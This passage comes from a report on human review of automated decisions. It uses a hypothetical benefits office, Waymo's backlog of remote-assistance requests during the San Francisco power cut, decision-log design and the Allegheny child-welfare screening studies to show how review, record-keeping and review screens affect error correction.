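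| The 50 riskiest passed claims | 0.1 | £15 | Yes |

Reviewing all 900 passed claims would cost £9,000 a day and prevent £1,500 of losses. A review breaks even when p, the chance of error, is 10 ÷ (200 × 0.75), or about 6.7%. Any claim with a higher chance of error is worth reviewing, whichever side of the threshold it falls on.

The value of a review depends heavily on whose loss is counted as L. A false fraud finding in Michigan brought money into the state and cost the worker several times the disputed benefit. If a wrong finding costs a worker $2,000 and a reviewer catches only one error in 10, each review prevents an expected loss of $170 at the 85% error rate. An agency that counted only its own losses could have valued the same review at zero or less.

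### What the rule leaves out

The most serious omission is the reviewer's own errors. A reviewer can replace a right output with a wrong one, and the rule treats that as impossible. Let *e* be the chance that a reviewer overturns a right output and *M* the loss when that happens. The rule then becomes

p × L × d − (1 − p) × e × M > r

The correction is small for stopped claims. If reviewers overturn 10% of the correct stops, and so pay claims they should have blocked, the value of a review falls from £90 to £82.

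It changes the answer for passed claims. A reviewer who caught 75% of the 10 bad claims would stop an average of 7.5 a day. If the same reviewer wrongly stopped eight of the 890 good claims, fewer than 1%, the review would do more harm than good even if it cost nothing.

The chance of catching an error also varies. It falls when reviewers are tired or hurried, and it may fall when errors are rare, because someone who finds one bad claim in 90 has little reason to expect another. It also depends on the kind of error. Michigan's staff, for example, could hardly notice a fault in a wage rule they were applying themselves. The office needs seeded test cases to estimate d and e.

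The office also needs to know p for passed claims to apply the rule, and it can learn this only by checking some of them. Under the rule, none of these checks would be made. Ten random checks a day would cost £100 and would include a bad claim about once every nine days.

Finally, L is an average. A £40 mistake may matter more to someone without savings than a £200 mistake does to someone else, but a rule that ranks cases by money would rank the £40 case lower. The law may also require a review that the calculation wouldn't justify.

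### How many reviewers the office needs

If a case takes 10 minutes and a reviewer spends six hours a day on reviews, one reviewer handles 36 cases a day. The 100 stopped claims therefore need three reviewers.

With only one reviewer, the office can cut the time per case to 3.6 minutes or let the queue grow by 64 cases a day. If the reviewer spent the full time on each case, they would correct about 16 wrong stops a day (36 × 0.6 × 0.75). Rushing through all 100 cases would correct more only if the reviewer still caught more than 27% of the wrong stops, and they would have less time to avoid making new errors.

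The third reviewer is easy to justify on these figures. Two reviewers leave 28 cases a day unchecked, and reviewing those would be worth £2,520, at £90 each. A third reviewer would cost £360 for a full day, at £10 a case.

Three reviewers still give the team spare capacity for only eight cases a day. If one reviewer is ill for a day, 28 cases carry over and take three and a half days to clear. If a faulty data feed triples the stops to 300 for one day, 192 cases carry over and take 24 working days to clear. An office that staffs for the average day needs a separate plan for a surge.

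### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a surge of requests for human confirmation on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistance agent for confirmation and waits for an answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests created a backlog.

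Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Signals started failing around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. An agent's answer may have got some of the cars moving again, so the 96% figure doesn't show that the confirmations were unnecessary.

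The delays also affected emergency services. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that Waymo vehicles held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests had delayed hotline answers as well as reviews, which made the problem harder to report.

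Outsiders can't work out how many agents would have been enough. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43, but doesn't give the number on duty during the power cut. Seven companies, including Waymo, answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but he found that none disclosed how often assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Even an accurate average would be a poor guide, because a blackout can make many cars send the same question at once.

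Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two kinds of failure are hard to separate here because Waymo had designed the cars to wait for an answer. The company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and after the power cut it said it was adapting them to its current scale.

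Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so they answer a shared question once instead of once per car. This gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

The order of reviews also matters. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean freeing particular cars first. A rule that values each case separately would not account for this.

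### When a case waits too long

Every queue needs a time limit and a fallback, and the office should set both before launch. The limit should be based on the harm that waiting causes, for example by considering how long a claimant can manage without money. Well before the limit, the software should alert a supervisor, who can move the case up the queue or bring in trained staff from other work.

If the limit passes anyway, the office can pay the claim, refuse it or keep holding it. If a stopped claim has a 60% chance of being good and either mistake loses £200, the expected loss is £120 from refusing it and £80 from paying it. Paying is the better fallback unless a wrong payment costs more than 1.5 times as much as a wrong refusal. Holding the claim postpones the risk of either mistake, but people with good claims wait longer for their money.

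People who learn about the time limit for automatic payment may submit false claims and wait. The office could instead pay part of the money, or pay only the claims with the lowest fraud scores and check them later. An action that nobody can undo, such as an AI agent deleting files, should not happen unless a reviewer approves it.

However, doing nothing is not always safe. A car that stops in an intersection while it waits for an answer is an obstacle, and pulling over would often be a better fallback. The right default depends on what happens to people during the wait.

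When the office pays a claim because time ran out, it should record that reason, not a reviewer's approval. If such payments become routine, the office is stopping more claims than it can check. It then has to hire more reviewers or raise the threshold for stopping a claim until its current staff can check every claim it stops.

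## Recording each decision so that it can be reconstructed

In a case system with a single status field, each new status overwrites the last, so the record can't show whether the office paid a claim because a reviewer approved it or because time ran out. In the benefits office, a claim that the model stopped and a reviewer released would end the day marked "paid", just like the 900 claims that nobody checked.

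If the reviewers make no mistakes, the day's final statuses are 960 claims paid and 40 refused. A better model that stopped only those 40 claims would produce the same totals without any reviewers. A supervisor who saw only the totals couldn't calculate an override rate or discover that the model wrongly stops 60 payments a day.

### The fields of the decision log

The log needs an entry for every step between the data and the payment. Suppose the model stops a claim because the claimant's address doesn't match the housing register. The claimant moved a week earlier, and the office's copy of the register dates from before the move.

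*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) justifies each question that a decision record must answer by considering what a reader could no longer do if it were left out. The last column applies the same test to the fields of the log.

| Field | Entry for claim 48213 | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | Claim 48213, first decision | Staff can't match an appeal to the decision |
| Input values | Address matches register: no. Claims from the same bank account in the past 90 days: 2. Rent: £640 a month | Nobody knows which facts the model used |
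| Source and time of data | Claim form, 3 March, 09:12. Register, copy of 20 February. Payment records, 3 March, 09:14 | Old data looks like a bad model |
| Versions | Model 4.2; data preparation code 31; threshold 0.70, set on 12 January; payment rules 12 | Nobody can rerun the case |
| Model output | Score 0.83, 3 March, 09:14 | Nobody can check a rerun against the original |
| Result of the rule | Payment stopped, claim sent to the review queue | An error in the rule looks like an error in the model |
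| Shown to the reviewer | Score, threshold, "address does not match". Tenancy agreement opened at 11:02. Date of register copy not shown | A misleading screen looks like a careless reviewer |
| Human action | Released by reviewer R17 at 11:08. Reason code: source data out of date. Note: "Tenancy starts 24 February" | Supervisors can't count causes or ask the right person |
| Effect | £640 sent at 11:09; bank confirmed receipt on 4 March | An override that never reached the payment system looks successful |

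The log should record both the input values the model received and the raw figures they came from. In Michigan, where the agency averaged wages over a quarter, a reviewer would have needed the original wages to find the fault and the averages to see what the software had done with those wages.

The reviewer may also see something different from what the model produced. A screen may show "high risk" instead of 0.83, or a fault may make it show the wrong score, as happened with a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

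New entries go below old ones and never replace them. If a supervisor stops claim 48213 again in April, the log shows both decisions. When a rule such as the time limit triggers a decision automatically, the author field shows that rule instead of a person.

Software can fill in every field except the reviewer's reason, which the reviewer should give at the time of the decision. Brandes points out that a reader can't distinguish an accurate reason written later from a rationalisation. He draws on American administrative law, where the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that courts judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted.

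### Why a later calculation can give a different score

In June, an auditor reruns claim 48213 and gets a score of 0.31, far below the threshold. It looks as if the model would not have stopped the claim and that R17 made up a reason for releasing it.

Both scores are correct. The register now reflects the move, so the addresses match. The model also counts claims from the same bank account over the past 90 days, and by June that period no longer includes the two claims it counted in March.

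Other causes are harder to spot. A data source may have corrected an old record without keeping the earlier value, or a programmer may have changed how the software treats a blank field. The office may have retrained the model, or moved the threshold so that the same score now leads to a different decision. Even an unchanged model can produce slightly different scores on new hardware or with a newer software library, which can change the decision when a score is right at the threshold.

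Recalculating the claim shows what the office would do with it today. That helps determine whether a fault persists, but it can't establish whether the March decision was sound.

### Replaying the case

To replay the claim, a developer loads the stored versions of the model, code, threshold and rules into a copy of the system that can't send payments or letters. They enter the stored inputs instead of fetching live data. The score should come out at 0.83, within a rounding margin the team set beforehand. The developer then checks that the rule stops the claim, and recreates the screen the reviewer saw. If the score doesn't match, something that affected the decision is missing from the log. Replaying a few random cases every week should reveal such gaps before an appeal does.

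Once the score matches, the developer can change one input at a time. Suppose that correcting only the address lowers the score to 0.38. In that case, the old register copy was enough to stop the payment. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation in Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

Even if the score matches, the inputs may have been false, so someone still has to compare them with the register copy of 20 February and trace the payment to the bank. Nobody can rerun the reviewer's judgement, because the reviewer, R17, now knows how the case ended. Brandes accepts a record that states why no one can re-derive the decision, because readers then won't mistake a judgement for a computation.

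To replay a decision, the office must also keep old model versions working. If a supplier hosts the model, the contract has to guarantee access to the old versions.

### When the output is generated text

A generative model, which writes text in response to instructions, requires a longer record. Suppose the office uses one to summarise claimants' files, and a summary leaves out a letter from the landlord. To reconstruct that summary, the office needs the whole prompt, including its standing instructions, the reviewer's request and any earlier messages. Many systems also search a collection of documents and add passages to the prompt. The log should include those passages word for word and in order, because the same search may return different ones next week. It should also include the exact model version and the settings, such as the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of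 each word is.

The output may still not repeat. These models usually pick each word, or piece of a word, at random from a weighted list. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model take the most likely option each time, but doesn't guarantee identical text. Computers round their calculations, and the rounding can depend on which other requests a server is handling. One different word can then change everything after it. The supplier may also update the model or withdraw it.

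The log therefore has to hold the complete text that the reviewer saw and any version that the reviewer edited. A replay can only estimate how often the error occurs. If a developer runs the stored prompt 50 times and two summaries omit the letter, the error is occasional. If 45 omit it, something in the prompt or the documents is probably the cause. Even if all 50 include it, the error rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

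Asking the model why it left out the letter can't fill a gap in the log. The model has no record of its earlier calculation, so it would write a new explanation, which might sound plausible.

### Reviewability

Even a perfect record of claim 48213 would not explain why the office relied on an old copy of the register, or who accepted a model with so many false alarms. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues that a review needs records of the whole process. The paper draws on English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine how a public body reached a decision rather than whether it was right.

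They divide the process into four stages:

- commissioning, which includes defining the problem, assessing the impact and buying the system
- model building, from data collection to testing
- decision-making, which covers deployment, use and consequences
- investigation, meaning audits and disclosure.

The decision log is a record of the decision-making stage, but its version numbers should let a reader find the records from earlier stages. In the benefits office, a reader who sees "model 4.2" in the log should be able to find the training data, the test results and the name of the manager who approved the model.

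At each stage, the organisation works out who may have to account to whom, then keeps records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to that audience. Records of use have to describe what staff actually do, because daily practice often departs from written procedure. Cobbe and colleagues also warn against recording everything, since an investigator with too much to sift through may learn very little. They don't specify a format for the records or report any trial of the framework.

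Brandes proposes a format for recording single decisions, and his tests show how little a computer can check. He made 164 faulty versions of three invented records, each with one defect, and checked them against a schema, a formal list of the fields a record must have. The check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, its limits and the way to challenge it were all empty. Brandes wrote both the schema and the defects, so the results don't measure how often real records fail.

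Brandes also examined 25 real statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements, though Brandes then checked the coding. Still, an office that makes the reason field compulsory should expect some useless entries, and someone has to read a sample of the entries.

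A log protected against tampering can still be incomplete, because staff may never have entered some cases. The benefits office could look for missing cases by comparing the log with the payment system's list.

### Override records in banks and health software

EU banks already have to keep records of overrides. The Capital Requirements Regulation ties the capital a bank needs to the risk of its lending. Under Article 107, *Approaches to credit risk*, a bank calculates that risk by a standard method or, with permission, from its own internal ratings. Staff may override a rating if, for example, they know a borrower has just lost its biggest customer. Article 172(3) requires the bank to document these overrides and analyse how the loans and other sums at risk performed afterwards.

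Suppose staff move 200 borrowers from a grade in which 3% default each year to one in which 1% do. Two defaults in the following year would support the staff's grade, and six would support the model's. In a group this small, two defaults could still be luck, because a group with a true default rate of 3% would have two or fewer about 6% of the time.

SAMA's *Overrides* (2006), a Saudi banking rule that no longer applies, required banks to track the performance of overrides separately and identify the staff who approve them. The EU guidance in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) separates overrides of a rating's inputs from overrides of its output. The benefits office should make the same distinction. If R17 corrects the address and lets the model score the claim again, the override points to a fault in the data, whereas releasing a claim whose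 inputs were all correct points to a fault in the model or the threshold.

The office can't copy the banks' analysis completely. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, whichever grade it chose. The office doesn't learn whether a refusal was right unless the claimant appeals or someone investigates, and it may never find out that a claim a reviewer released was fraudulent. It would have to investigate a sample of both refused and released claims.

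The American certification rule for health software requires a simpler record for *evidence-based* decision support, such as a drug warning taken from a clinical guideline. The official explainer *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists the minimum data as the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date, the location and any feedback from the user. The software must also let selected users export the data in a computable format, according to the rule text in *Decision support interventions* (2025).

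A hospital could learn from such an export that doctors dismiss a certain warning 95% of the time. It couldn't tell whether they were right to do so, because the minimum leaves out the patient data behind the warning and what happened to the patient. Predictive tools are a separate category under the rule, so this minimum doesn't cover them.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule from the US office that runs the certification programme, revises the decision-support criterion from 28 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the revision drops the requirements for source attributes, which describe what a tool is based on, and for managing the risks of predictive tools. The article's list of main changes doesn't mention the feedback export, but the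 export could still be changed or removed. A hospital that depends on it should check the amended text and write the function into its contract.

### Who can use the log

A reviewer can look up what happened after an override, for example whether the claimant received the £640 and whether anyone updated the register. The tutors who doubted that their corrections mattered had no such confirmation. Reviewers can also learn from colleagues' decisions on similar claims, preferably after reaching their own view.

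An auditor can use the records to replay a sample of decisions, compare groups of claimants and check whether reviewers treat similar claims alike. Several overseers can use the same records. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while safety officers watch for drift, a change in the model's performance over time.

The claimant needs a plain-language extract that shows the data used, its source and date, the result and how to contest it. The person behind claim 48213 would recognise the old address at once. The extract has to leave out other people's details, such as who else used the same bank account.

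Developers can trace an error to the data, the code, the model or the screen. For claim 48213, that means repairing the register feed before changing the model. Developers can also use logged overrides to test new releases and, with care, as training data.

### Storage, privacy and the monitoring of staff

Storage is cheap for a system like the benefits office's. At 20 kilobytes a record, 1,000 claims a day take up about 5 gigabytes in a year of 250 working days. Adding 5 megabytes of scanned documents to each record raises that to 1.25 terabytes. The log can instead point to the documents, as long as the document store never overwrites them.

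Privacy is a bigger problem, because the log gathers in one place the addresses, bank details and medical letters that an office would otherwise keep apart. Cobbe and colleagues note that leaks of such records could harm people, and that the records could attract the interest of police or surveillance agencies. They recommend encryption, restricted access and a record of who opens the log.

Deleting records early limits this risk but can make an appeal impossible. The AI Act's minimum of six months would have been far too short in Michigan, where in 2017 the agency was still re-examining findings from 2013. The benefits office could keep full records until the time for appeals and audits has passed, then delete names, notes and documents and keep the scores, versions and reason codes. Unusual combinations of the remaining data may still identify someone, so these records need a deletion date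 too.

The log is also a means of monitoring the reviewers. R17's entry shows that the decision came six minutes after the tenancy agreement was opened, and a manager could easily rank reviewers using thousands of such times. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the changes positive. But 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and described their own workplaces, so these shares may not hold elsewhere.

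One respondent described colleagues who changed large numbers of records to meet their performance targets and changed them back after the audit. A log that keeps every version would preserve both sets of changes, as long as the people with the targets can't edit or delete its entries.

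## Showing reviewers what they need to judge an output

When the model stopped claim 48213, the review screen showed a score of 0.83, the threshold of 0.70 and the words "address does not match". This explained why the claim was in the queue but didn't help reviewer R17 decide whether the model was wrong. R17 released the money only after opening the tenancy agreement, which the model had not used.

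A reviewer needs to know whether a particular output is wrong, but much of the research on explaining AI is about how the model arrived at the output. Even a complete and accurate account of the 0.83 would not have let R17 tell whether the claimant was an honest person who had just moved or a fraudster with a false address.

### What the screen can show

| Item | For claim 48213 | Use to the reviewer | Risk |
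|---|---|---|---|
| Source records | Tenancy agreement, claim form, payment history | Check whether a fact is true | A hurried reviewer skips them |
| Inputs the model used | Address matches register: no. Claims from the same account: 2 | Compare them with the records | The summary replaces the records |
| Age of the data, and gaps | Register copy of 20 February | See whether a fact may have changed | Reviewers ignore a warning that appears on every claim |
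| Uncertainty | Of 100 stopped claims, 60 are good | Judge how readily to disagree | An average reveals little about one claim |
| Feature contributions | The address raised the score by 0.45 | Choose which fact to check first | A large number looks like proof |
| Similar past cases | Earlier claims with a new address, and how they ended | See whether the pattern usually means fraud | Old mistakes look like precedent |
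| Known limits | No tests on self-employed claimants | Spot a case the model handles badly | Nobody reads text that never changes |

Adding the date of the register copy would have taken almost no effort. The tenancy began on 24 February, four days after that date, so a reviewer who saw both dates would have understood the mismatch immediately.

The screen should also distinguish missing data from a true zero. Software often stores a missing number as zero, so "0 previous claims" can mean that the person has never claimed before or that a database query failed.

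Reviewers can easily misread a score of 0.83 as an 83% chance that the office should not pay. If that were right, more than 70 of the 100 claims above the threshold would be bad. Only 40 are, so the score ranks claims and doesn't measure a probability. The screen would be more useful if it showed that the model is wrong about six in ten of the claims it stops.

Past cases help reviewers judge a claim only if someone investigated them. If the office refused 20 similar claims without investigating any, the refusals show how reviewers decided but not whether the claimants were honest. The screen should therefore list only investigated cases.

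### Splitting a score into contributions

A *feature* is an input to a model, and its *feature contribution* is how much it moved the score. Suppose the office's model starts from the average score of all claims and adds each feature's contribution.

| | Claim 48213 |
|---|---|
| Average claim | 0.20 |
| Address does not match register | +0.45 |
| Two claims from the same bank account | +0.15 |
| Rent of £640 | +0.03 |
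| Score | 0.83 |

Without the mismatch, the score falls to 0.38, as in the replay, so the contributions correctly point R17 to the address. But they would be the same if the claimant had invented the address, because the model's input would still be "no".

In most modern models, the effect of one input depends on the others, so how much each one contributed is partly a matter of convention. Suppose an address mismatch alone adds 0.10, a shared bank account alone adds 0.20, and the two together add 0.60. If the calculation starts with the address, the address gets 0.10 and the account gets the remaining 0.50; if it starts with the account, the account gets 0.20 and the address gets 0.40. A common method, the *Shapley value*, averages over all possible orders, which gives the address 0.25 and the account 0.35. Another method could divide the same 0.60 differently without being wrong, so reviewers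 shouldn't read much into small differences between contributions.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether staff notice wrong scores in real work. Call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to send a report of abuse or neglect for investigation ("screen it in") or screen it out. They hear the caller's account and can look up the family's records.

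In August 2016 the county added the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each referral a score from 1 to 20. One model estimates the risk that a child will be placed in care outside the home, and another estimates the risk of a further referral. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the referral. A placement score of 18 or more makes the referral a "mandatory" screen-in, though a worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

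The fault was in the queries that fetched the data. Some returned zero when the family's records contained another value, so the tool often displayed a score that was too low, and sometimes one that was too high. Most errors were small. The county later recalculated the scores from corrected data, so the scores workers saw could be compared with the ones they should have seen.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied 11,802 referrals in which the worker saw a score and legally had a choice.

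| Referrals | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All with the mandatory label | 66% |
| With the mandatory label in error | 57% |
| Displayed score 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11 to 15, all others | Around 30% |

The last two rows differ because workers did not simply follow the tool. Investigations tended to support the workers' choices. Among screened-in referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

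Workers also took the tool into account. They screened in about 45% of referrals both before and after its introduction, but their choices shifted towards the cases it rated as dangerous. They screened in 71% of the referrals that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% before the tool.

Allegheny's staff were less successful at correcting overstated scores. Outside the highest band, they screened in these referrals about as often as those with correct scores. This is a problem for the benefits office, which needs its reviewers to correct wrong stops, because a wrong stop is an overstated score.

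### Why access to the records may have mattered

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers still had the original records. A worker who looked up a family could find the earlier contact with child welfare that the faulty query had turned into a zero. Many workers had also done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without a score.

The tool displayed neither its inputs nor any explanation. The researchers say that if it had displayed them, workers might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have trusted the neat summary and stopped opening the records. The study can't show which is more likely.

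Correcting individual cases did not reveal the fault. According to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022), it lasted until February 2019, and workers didn't know about it during the study period. A worker who screened in a family despite a low score had no reason to suspect a broken query, since a model can be wrong even with correct data. If the screen had shown "previous referrals: 0" next to a record that listed five, the worker would have had a specific error to report.

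### What a second analysis changed

The errors in the scores were not random, which makes the results harder to interpret. A false zero can lower a score only when the true count is above zero, so the fault affected some families more than others. Workers may also have worried about those families because of something that came up in the phone call, so a worker who never opened the records could seem to be correcting the tool.

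Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied this problem in a longer paper, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They could partly predict the errors from the details of a case, which confirmed that the fault wasn't random, but neither they nor the county could reproduce it.

Among referrals with the same correct score, and allowing for the month, the worker and the type of allegation, the odds that a worker screened a referral in were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. Once investigated, the referrals with scores that were too low also had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. These families therefore seem to have been at greater risk than even the correct score implied.

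This is good evidence that workers used information beyond the score and used it well. It is weaker evidence that they detected the fault, since they may have responded to something the model would have missed even with perfect data. The outcomes also cover only the referrals that workers screened in, so the comparison doesn't count cases where they screened out a child who needed help.

Of 2,849 referrals that should have had the mandatory label after the tool arrived, 1,958 didn't, yet workers screened them in about as often as those that did. Many of the unlabeled referrals still had fairly high scores, which may be part of the reason.

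The evidence on mistaken labels is much weaker. The second analysis found only 41 of them. In a group of that size, a rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the gap between 66% and 57% in the first study could be chance. Fogliato and colleagues found hints of the opposite problem. A mistaken label seemed to make workers more likely to screen a referral in and investigators less likely to find that the family needed services. Neither result was statistically significant by their standard, but they reported a slight tendency towards automation bias where the label appeared.

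### Newer staff followed the scores more closely

Cheng and Chouldechova asked whether Allegheny workers who had learned to judge referrals without a score used the tool differently from colleagues who started later. Their data covered 76 workers and 28,736 referrals. Eleven of the workers had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool arrived, and 16 had started later and handled at least 300.

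Each extra point on the displayed score was associated with a 0.8 percentage point increase in the chance that an experienced worker would screen in a similar referral, and a 1.11 point increase for newer workers. Across the whole scale from 1 to 20, the difference is about 15 percentage points for experienced workers and 21 for newer ones.

Following the score more closely isn't necessarily worse, and the study did not measure decision quality. It found no convincing evidence that experienced workers were better at compensating for the fault. Both groups screened in more referrals when the score was too low. The researchers describe overstated scores as "sticky", possibly because they are harder to spot and staff would rather investigate a safe family than miss a child in danger.

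The pattern still matters for an office whose experienced reviewers will eventually leave. The office can preserve their skills by having new reviewers judge some claims from the records alone before they start using the model.

### Scores that caseworkers argued away

Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, did something close to this with every referral. Teams discussed the family's history and the new report and reached an initial view before looking at the score, if they had access to it. The county assigned that access at random. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 referrals, with and without scores.

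The county's tool also used a scale from 1 to 20. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in the middle useless. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". Caseworkers had to decide whether to investigate, and a middling score didn't favour either option.

The same screen showed how often children at each score entered care outside the home within two years. The rate was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20. But caseworkers discussed only the score, which suggests that people may ignore a probability shown next to a large, prominent number.

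When a score contradicted their view, caseworkers usually dismissed it, arguing that the tool gave too much weight to old events or particular risk factors, or that it lacked context. Some of this was correct, since the tool used nothing from the current report. But several caseworkers expected a high score because of a parent's criminal record, which the tool didn't use. Their training had lasted three hours and left out most of the technical detail.

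Only two decisions changed because of a high score, both in favour of further action. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and looked again at the uncertain evidence. The researchers found no overall link between scores and decisions.

Eiermann and colleagues did not check whether the caseworkers or the scores were right, so this isn't necessarily algorithm aversion. They also studied only one county, soon after it introduced the tool, and the teams knew they were on camera. The transcripts still show that a team can follow the procedure for consulting a model while the model has almost no influence on the team's decisions.

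### Do explanations help people catch errors?

In the county studies, researchers could not control what the screen showed. Experiments can change one part of the screen at a time, but their participants usually know less about the subject and have less at stake.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues recruited 3,800 people for four experiments on predicting New York apartment prices. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same model predictions, but only some could also see how the model worked, including the weight it gave to each feature. Some versions of the model used two features and others used eight.

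In the first experiment, people who could see the weights of a two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict. The experiment ended with two odd apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. But people who could see a model's weights were less likely to correct these mistakes. The second experiment used lower prices, to match the rest of the country, and produced much the same result.

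The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself, so in the fourth experiment they gave some participants a short note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. With the note, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Telling reviewers what is unusual about a case may help them catch errors more than a full account of the model would.

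Language models make it easy to attach a fluent reason to any output. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), such reasons made people rely on predictions more, but people's accuracy didn't meaningfully change. Much of the increase in reliance came from trials in which the prediction was wrong, though this finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs a follow-up.

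*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports somewhat better results. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%, with no measurable drop in corrective overrides. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. They also found that splitting the advice by the type of data behind it was associated with fewer corrective overrides, so a more detailed output isn't necessarily easier to check.

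An explanation of the system's uncertainty could tell people where to be careful, but it didn't show the expected advantage over ordinary explanations in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). In that study, people judged claims with the help of an AI system, and those who received explanations of its uncertainty had mixed views of them. Across the study, participants reported using explanations in 55.5% of cases where the system was right and 48.1% of cases where it was wrong. Some said they had found errors by comparing the explanation with the evidence.

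That last observation fits with Allegheny. An explanation is most useful when it makes a claim the reader can check against other evidence. Without such evidence, a good explanation and a bad one can look alike, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) warns that a fluent but incorrect rationale may hide an error.

These experiments used different tasks and had different results on how much harm explanations do, but none shows that explanations reliably help people spot wrong outputs. An office that adds explanations to its review screen should therefore not count them as a safeguard until its own tests show that they work.

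### Deciding before seeing the output

In the third apartment experiment, participants estimated the price themselves before seeing the model, then gave a second estimate. Those who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people noticed the odd layout because they had looked at the apartment before the model's details took up their attention. Other differences between the experiments may also have contributed.

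Fogliato and colleagues, however, describe the results of asking for a decision first as mixed, citing work that includes a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues. Douglas County shows that people who have already committed to an answer may look for flaws in the model instead of reconsidering the case.

The procedure protects reviewers from copying the model, but it may also lead them to dismiss the model when it is right. Which risk matters more depends on who is usually correct when the two disagree. In the benefits office, the model is wrong about 60% of the claims it stops, so the office has more reason to protect the reviewer's judgement. If the model were right about 95% of them, a reviewer who stuck to a first impression could do a lot of damage.

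A first verdict also gives the office the record it needs to measure automation bias.

### A screen for the benefits office

Hiding the score altogether, as DWP does, keeps it from influencing reviewers' judgement but leaves them unable to question the model. The benefits office can avoid this problem by showing reviewers the evidence first, then the model's reasons after they have entered a provisional decision.

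| Element | When it appears | Reason to include it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source records | First | Allegheny's staff had them and often acted correctly when scores were too low | The study can't prove that the records were the cause |
| Inputs next to the records, with dates and gaps marked | First | False zeros distorted Allegheny's scores until 2019 | Staff might read the inputs and skip the records |
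| Short note on unusual or conflicting data | First | A note removed the disadvantage in the apartment experiment | The test used laypeople and two odd apartments |
| Provisional verdict | Before the score | People corrected more errors after estimating first | Results elsewhere are mixed |
| Error rate for stopped claims, with the raw score in small type | After the verdict | Douglas County's staff couldn't use middling scores | They also ignored the rates on their screen |
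| The one or two largest contributions, each with a link to the record | After the verdict | Some people found errors by checking explanations against evidence | Explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs |
| What the model leaves out | After the verdict | Douglas County's staff guessed, sometimes wrongly | Nobody has shown that such a list changes decisions |

For claim 48213, R17 would first see the claim form, the tenancy agreement and a note: "Tenancy starts 24 February. Register copy dates from 20 February." After R17 entered "release", the screen would show that most of the score came from the address mismatch. Since R17 had already resolved the mismatch, confirming the release would take seconds. If the model had also found a second claim for the same rent, R17 would learn of it before the payment was sent.

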